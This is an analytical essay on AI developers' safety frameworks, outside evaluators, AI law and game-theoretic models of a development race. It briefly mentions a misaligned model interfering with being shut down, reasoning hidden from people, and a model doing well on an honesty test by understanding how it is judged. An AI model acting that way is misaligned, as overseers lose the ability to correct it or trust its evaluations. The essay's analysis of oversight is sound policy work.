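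The better criticism is that if every developer promises to stop only when it is safely ahead or when its rivals are careful too, each can reasonably continue because the others do. Cotra expected this kind of pressure. Still, the old pledge was worth less than it seemed if Anthropic would have abandoned it when it mattered, and the new version at least makes the limits of the company's promises clear to outsiders.

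### What the later versions added

After readers asked, Anthropic clarified in April that the new policy did not rule out other pauses. Version 3.4, from July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to improve safety even in cases the promises don't cover (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*). Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview that spring and delayed pretraining in the autumn without being obliged to.

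The July version also narrowed the automated research threshold. Anthropic would not treat it as crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace stayed constant because other sources of progress were running out. In that case, Anthropic might expect the trend to continue instead of speeding up. This is defensible if the danger comes from acceleration. But nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI, and a company could use this uncertainty to explain away a warning sign.

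By November Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish article that relies on the *Financial Times*. The news came just before the company's share offering, so it is modest evidence that the new rules can still lead Anthropic to admit something inconvenient, as the people who wrote them had hoped.

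### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the new version, a model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, conclude that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's.

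On paper, this is stricter than Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's conditions require a rival to have released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic's strongest promise lapses as soon as the company stops believing it has a significant lead. But OpenAI decides whether its conditions are met, and its leaders can overrule their safety advisers.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, for cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing it less than four weeks after first warning that the model might reach that level. It justified the release by saying that Astra's safeguards were adequate, so it did not need the clause about rivals. No outsider could have prevented the release by disagreeing with OpenAI's judgement. The framework probably contributed to the August hold on OpenAI's largest planned training run, although the attack on Hugging Face was also a reason.

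### How specific are the other frameworks?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework is hard to reconcile with this, since it allows the company to continue in a dangerous industry because stopping alone might make things worse. The Seoul promises were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them.

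Companies' safety frameworks differed widely on loss of control. In September 2025 Google DeepMind expanded its framework to cover the possibility that a misaligned model might interfere with people's ability to direct, change or shut it down. The company also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

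xAI gave an exact figure in August 2025. It would deploy a model only if the model lied in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a public test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. This is precise and easy to check, but a model that lies to its users 49% of the time would pass. The test also measures ordinary dishonesty, and a model that understood how its developer judged it might do very well.

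*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from every framework would have scored 52%, so every company could have improved substantially by adopting practices others already used. Most companies had not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or defined a capability level at which they would pause. The study graded what companies wrote, not whether they complied, and it came before Anthropic's rewrite.

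The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, publishes an AI Safety Index that covers company behaviour more broadly. Outside experts grade companies on public information and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received C+ and Google DeepMind C, while Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers received D or lower. No company did better than D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, the category most relevant to Cotra's argument. The grades predate the developers' changes of 2026 and involve a lot of judgement, and the institute has a strong view about the industry.

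### METR inside Anthropic

Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* recounts that Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees, and that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams.

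METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what it was. Other evaluators have less freedom, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

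The evaluators have less access than employees in some respects. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share details of the architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR also keeps its embedded team's work from its other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

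These are ordinary commercial precautions, but they may conceal important information. A model's architecture affects how much of its reasoning appears in text that people can read, and by late 2026 employees feared that more of the most advanced models' reasoning was hidden. Reuters reported that developers and evaluators had clashed over such information, which can be both a trade secret and relevant to the risk. Earlier that week, it had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. One of its sources said Anthropic became more open in the negotiations that followed.

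Mowshowitz praised the original commitment but wrote in thezvi that it had not fully held up in practice, because full access is expensive and annoying for a company with intellectual property to protect. The promise still changed what outsiders know, since METR needed Anthropic's data and staff to estimate how much the company's progress had sped up.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a cybersecurity company, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside big banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. METR's team has to read an employee's share of documents while designing its own tests. Krell thought the real test would be whether Anthropic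 adds evaluators as its models improve.

Bank examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement. METR can't stop a training run, but it can tell the public what it found, which makes it harder for Anthropic to abandon a promise quietly. Because embedded evaluators can't enforce promises, they are more useful alongside a law that requires action on their findings.

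### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. These rules require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. But the Commission would find it much harder to stop an American company from training a model in the United States and using it internally.

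California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each, so a company's own promises are enforceable. But a company can still change its promises if it publishes the new version and explains the change. Even if Anthropic had written its pause pledge into its California framework, it could still have removed it.

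Companies can also keep their most ambitious promises out of the legally enforceable document. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so its Responsible Scaling Policy is mostly voluntary. Mowshowitz considers this proof that a developer will write one document for the law and another "for real". Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on catastrophic risks rather than every legal duty. Both may be right, but a company that can be fined for breaking only one of the documents has good reason to be more careful about what it promises in that one.

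New York's RAISE Act, which is similar to California's law, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will add independent audits from 2028. Auditors could answer some of the questions about tests and compliance that companies now answer for themselves, but the models that worry Cotra may be built before the audits begin.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is not legally binding. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee safety. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. The accord covers more developers than METR's arrangement with Anthropic but commits each of them to much less.

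### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei's proposals became stricter during 2026. In June, he compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that approved testers should check models trained with more than a certain amount of compute for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed. He thought transparency laws had been the right first step when the risks were vague, but were no longer enough.

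Anthropic published a more detailed framework at the same time. Developers would report on their risks at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Evaluators would also be rated and assigned to companies, so that a developer could not choose the most lenient one. This would remove one of the main weaknesses of the arrangement Anthropic later made with METR.

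In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The proposals now covered what happens inside a company as well as what it sells. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones. The government could block training or deployment of a model whose capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safety.

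That last power would restore much of the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February, but as a law that applies to everyone. This is consistent with Anthropic's argument that a pause works only if rivals pause too. Amodei also argued that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. He wanted federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed, and he did not want compliance with them to protect companies from lawsuits. Both positions are evidence against the suspicion that he wanted a weak federal law to replace stronger state ones.

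Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that the rules would entrench incumbents. He thought rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and "close the club" behind them. He also complained that Amodei had much to say about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

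The complaint about officials is serious, and Amodei's June essay only partly answered it by limiting the blocking power to four named risks and calling for safeguards against political favouritism. The complaint about incumbents is less convincing. A compute threshold would exempt most small companies, and a waiting period would hurt the leaders most, since their rivals could catch up. But a newcomer that reached the frontier would face fixed legal and testing costs that Anthropic could afford more easily. Whether the law entrenched incumbents would depend on details Amodei had only outlined, such as who licenses the testers and where the thresholds lie.

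Others wanted him to go further. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

Neither proposal is likely to become law soon. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin estimates that the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in November 2026. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted in favour. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as requiring developers to protect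 their models' weights from theft before they train more powerful ones.

### Promises and claim 2

Anthropic gave up its pledge before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. This supports claim 2 more strongly than a promise broken in an emergency would, because the company had time to think and concluded that it should not bind itself. OpenAI wrote its own exception ten months earlier. If the least cautious developer sets the conditions for everyone else, as Cotra expected, it does so through these clauses.

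Anthropic has also behaved better than its policy required. It delayed pretraining and let METR publish without a veto, giving up some time and secrecy. These decisions are evidence against claim 2, but outsiders can't count on similar decisions in the future, because the same executives could decide differently if a delay would last six months instead of six weeks. The old pledge was meant to remove that discretion. By the end of 2026, only a law could have removed it for all the leading companies at once, and no US law allowed the government to order a developer to stop training.

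## Does it help if only some developers are careful?

Without a law that binds every leading developer, each company decides for itself how careful to be. Cotra thought this could make the naive safety effort assumption "effectively accurate" even if many companies were more careful than Magma, because the least cautious companies would race ahead.

The least cautious developer need not be reckless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. The most optimistic of them then goes first, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead with it.

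### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions.

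A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability, *µ*, is large, ability mostly decides the race and skimping on safety gains a team little. When *µ* is small, a reckless team can easily overtake a more capable one.

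Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by ε*se*/*µ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that value is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety.

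With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of ½, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If their enmity falls to 0.5, they choose complete safety and the risk disappears. With five teams and the original enmity and *µ*, the risk is 80%.

More information makes the race more dangerous. If two teams know each other's capability, the weaker one knows how far behind it is. To overtake a leader whose advantage is Δ, it has to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. This is worth doing unless the leader's safety is at or below Δ/*e*, so the leader lowers its safety to that level to stay ahead. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can keep its safety at 0.6, while one that is 0.1 ahead can keep it only at 0.1. The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams when *µ* = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

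| What the teams know | Full enmity (*e* = 1) | Half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 42% |

This complicates the case for developers publishing more about their unreleased models, which Cotra supports. However, Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can hinder the trust that lowers enmity. Their model also leaves out any way for a team to prove that it has slowed down, which embedded evaluators and public accounts of compute are meant to provide.

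### What one careful team changes

In these equilibria all the teams have the same enmity and follow the same strategy. Cotra worries about a field where only some developers are careful. Armstrong and colleagues did not analyse that case, but their rules are enough to work it out. Suppose there are two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, with full enmity and *µ* = 1, and one of them always chooses complete safety.

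If the other team stays at a safety level of ½, it wins seven times in eight, and the risk of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%. But the other team no longer needs to cut so many corners, so its best choice is now a safety level of about 0.82. It still wins two times in three, and the risk falls to about 12%. Most of the reduction in risk comes from the change in the other team's behaviour.

The benefit is much smaller with three teams. When all three compete as usual, the risk is 67%. If one commits to complete safety and the other two respond in their own best interest, the risk is about 50%, because those two are still competing with each other.

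The model makes several simplifying assumptions, including that teams choose once, the winner takes everything, and precautions never help anyone build a better product. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed as they go. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one pattern of behaviour, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader races until it is some chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. A leader can therefore be careful without government intervention, but it may stop pausing once its rival has caught up. If the risk of disaster grows in proportion to the distance beyond the safe level, there is also an equilibrium in which the firms race,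 even if safety research advances almost as fast as capability can.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants responded to their opponent's last move and to who was ahead, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The game was stylised and its participants were not running real companies, but the result suggests that a careful leader should worry most about the developer just behind it.

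### How much time does a leader have?

In Karnofsky's scenario, the careful developer Magma has at least six months before a rival is likely to deploy a comparable system. Amodei's estimates in a November essay, reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, imply that a US company could hardly expect that long a lead over American competitors, though it might lead Chinese ones by as much as 6 to 12 months.

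Anthropic's six-week delay therefore uses up much less of its lead over China, between an eighth and a quarter. How much of a lead a delay uses up also depends on what the company delays. While Anthropic held back Mythos, it could keep improving its models, and it was still at the frontier in the autumn. Delaying pretraining postpones the next model, so each week of delay should use up more of the lead.

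The gap with China is harder to measure because Chinese developers partly depend on American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average, based on public release dates. ChinaTalk adds about two months to that figure because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, whereas Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

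Leading US companies have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. The think tank IFP, cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that on past trends this should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. They can also buy training data and practice environments more cheaply a few months after US companies do, and use methods that others have already shown to work.

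If this is right, a US slowdown would also slow China. If US companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would have roughly six months' less progress to learn from, and the real gap might hardly change. Restricting US companies' compute, or their use of AI to automate research, would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate alone without falling behind.

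The estimate of how much Chinese companies gain from distillation is based on little evidence and may already be out of date. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its countermeasures have cut the data harvested for distillation by 90 to 99%, though it expects people to find ways around them. If the countermeasures last, Chinese developers will fall further behind, but their progress will also depend less on what US companies release, so the US would lose more of its lead by pausing.

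Other writers also doubt that caution would hand the race to China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that America had a tenfold advantage in compute, equal to one or two years, and argued that safety rules would have too little effect to matter. Those rules were much milder than a limit on the pace of development, but the figures still suggest that a US developer that pauses for a few weeks has more to fear from another US developer than from a Chinese one.

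In public, however, people talk mostly about China. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that Trump rejected calls to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Anthropic argues that democracies, not authoritarian governments, must lead in developing and deploying AI. In the race model's terms, both are giving reasons for high enmity. Anthropic's reason may be a good one, but a developer that thinks a rival's victory would be terrible will accept more risk to prevent it.

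### What Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers did

Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal to slow down, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Only Altman made a specific commitment, which was to admit embedded evaluators.

Google initially restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Freedom Bunker reports that Google then released four frontier Gemini 4 models between the middle of October and 18 November. Google claimed that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an independent index of coding agents. During these weeks, OpenAI was replacing a model it had shelved, and Anthropic was delaying its next pretraining run.

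The leader pausing while the follower races is what *Cooperating against Catastrophe* would predict. But Google must have begun work on these models before Amodei asked for a slowdown, and a busy release schedule doesn't show how carefully a company tested. A September remark by Google's Logan Kilpatrick is more revealing. He said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Amodei wants a waiting period to control this process. Google's 2025 framework gave it a rule for reviewing such signs, but its releases don't suggest that it slowed down in response.

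Meta also delayed a Muse model, and Zuckerberg attributed the delay to safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He implied, however, that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. These positions are compatible, since a company can fix its own product and leave others to do the same. They would not satisfy Cotra, because a developer that delays only when it sees a fault in its own model relies on those faults being visible. Meta's first safety framework, from 2025, did not cover loss of control.

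Musk's endorsement is the main evidence of restraint at xAI in these months, and it required no sacrifice from the company. xAI's 2025 policy, which sets a lenient limit on lying, is still the best guide to its standards. If xAI reached the front with rules like that, Cotra's claim about the least cautious developer would fit the situation well.

Chinese developers have been catching up partly through distillation, which means training on the output of other models, including their competitors'. ChinaTalk summarises Anthropic's disclosures about large efforts to collect output from its models, though these are a competitor's accusations. In February 2026 Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges by Chinese companies, of which roughly 13 million came from MiniMax and concentrated on coding. In September it reported that Alibaba had collected 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering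 and long tasks, and that Xiaomi had collected its customers' coding sessions. IFP's estimate of how much distillation achieves is based partly on DeepSeek's own experiments with distilling its R1 model.

This method lets a developer copy a model's skills without adopting the safeguards around it. A careful leader may filter dangerous requests, monitor its agents and delay a release, yet some months later a rival can offer much of the same ability without these precautions. The most useful skills to copy are also among the most dangerous. A model that programs independently can help build its successor and write code to attack other people's systems.

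Chinese officials were unlikely to endorse an American plan to slow down. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and shut the country out of global AI governance. The proposal did include eventual international coordination with China, but Amodei also wants democracies to stay ahead, which gives Chinese readers some reason to be suspicious.

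### Does a developer have to race?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (AI Impacts, December 2022), Katja Grace objected to describing AI development as an arms race. In a true arms race, she argued, each side does better by building weapons whatever the other does. In her example, weapons cost one unit, and a side that builds them alone takes ten units from the other. But if building destroys everyone, nobody has a reason to build, even when a rival is about to.

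Her intermediate game is closer to the dispute about AI. If either side builds, there is some chance that both lose ten units. If they survive, the payoffs are the same as in the original arms race. At a 50% chance of destruction, a side that builds alone expects to lose one unit, so it is better off abstaining if its rival abstains. If its rival builds, it expects to lose six units by building too and ten by abstaining, so it should build. Grace worked through the 50% case, and the table uses her numbers for other probabilities.

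| Chance that building destroys both sides | Best choice if the rival abstains | Best choice if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Abstain | Build |
| Above 90% | Abstain | Abstain |

The exact thresholds mean little, because Grace invented the costs and prizes. Relative to the cost of research, human extinction would be far worse than the game's loss of ten units, so a reasonable player should abstain at much lower probabilities of disaster. The table better shows where people disagree. Someone who believes, as Amodei does, that AI can be built safely, and who thinks the prize is large, will see an arms race, while someone who expects disaster will see a trap that everybody would be better off avoiding.

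Grace also built a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capability. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts no effort into safety and is a little more likely to use its victory badly. The careful side's best strategy is still to put all its effort into safety, even though it then has no chance of winning. Half of its safety work also benefits the rival, and it is better for the rival to win with some safety than for the careful side to win with hardly any.

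This is the most hopeful argument for a lone careful developer, because the developer can lose the race and still make the outcome safer, provided the rival uses its research. Filters for weapons questions are fairly easy to copy, and a company will want them if the law or its customers demand them. Rivals are less likely to adopt a method that makes a model slower or less useful. Grace admitted that her models were flawed and claimed only that it isn't obvious whether going faster helps.

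She also gave historical examples. Countries have largely avoided human cloning without a treaty, even though pursuing it might give a country an advantage. In the 1970s, biologists agreed to suspend certain recombinant DNA experiments and then follow guidelines. For about three decades, US regulators did not allow human trials of vaccines against strep A, which kills around 500,000 people a year. These cases show that people do give up valuable technologies, sometimes unwisely. But none involved a handful of companies already earning tens of billions of dollars from the technology, with investors expecting more.

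More recent models reach different results on whether self-interest is enough. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries choose between racing and a moratorium. A country that races and wins has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If two equally strong countries both keep to the moratorium, each has an expected payoff of 1 − *W*/2. Racing alone would be worth only 0.85 even if it guaranteed victory, so a country has no reason to break the moratorium if *W* is below 0.3. If the loser gets nothing, racing alone is the better choice once it raises a country's chance of victory from 50% to about 59%.

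*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. Its argument is that a catastrophe would harm everyone equally, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares deploying first with letting a rival deploy first. The developer therefore races however large the catastrophe would be.

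That result applies if a developer assumes that somebody will deploy a dangerous system. If its restraint could mean that nobody deploys one, the catastrophe no longer cancels out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) builds its case on this point. It disputes the view that each side should race whatever its rival does, arguing that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people assume and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race as well. A developer that justifies its speed by pointing to its rivals is therefore partly responsible for how fast they go.

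### Racing to set an example

Anthropic's answer to this criticism is the "race to the top". The company stays at the frontier to show that responsible practices are possible, and relies on competition for staff and customers to spread them. In his November essay, which thezvi quotes, Amodei wrote that when people accept a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he wrote, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

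The mechanism is plausible, and Altman's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators is a good example of one company following another. Mowshowitz liked the recruitment idea but pointed out that candidates might name whatever practice they thought Anthropic wanted to hear, which would mislead the other companies.

His larger objection was that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, so it encourages other companies to copy both its safety practices and its speed. He thought this would do more harm than good if even Anthropic's practices are inadequate. He also argued that a company can set an example from second place, or from a tie for first, without pushing the frontier forward.

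Companies have copied Anthropic's easier practices more readily than its more demanding ones. Many developers published safety frameworks, but Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause alone partly because the hoped-for industry standards had not fully developed. Anthropic can argue that a company in second place has less influence over laws, attracts fewer researchers and cannot study the most dangerous models directly. It has a point about research, since only a company with a frontier model could have found the faults that Anthropic reported in Mythos 5.

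The race model can also help assess whether a careful company should enter at all. When two teams know nothing of each other's capability, the risk of disaster at full enmity is 50%. Adding a third team that is equally ready to cut corners raises the risk to 67%. Adding a completely safe third team leaves it at about 50%, because the safe team occasionally wins but its entry pushes the others to cut slightly more corners. On this calculation, even a perfectly careful entrant does no good merely by competing. The case for Anthropic's strategy has to depend on things the model leaves out, such as safety research that rivals actually use, a reduction in enmity, or a law that all of them have to follow.
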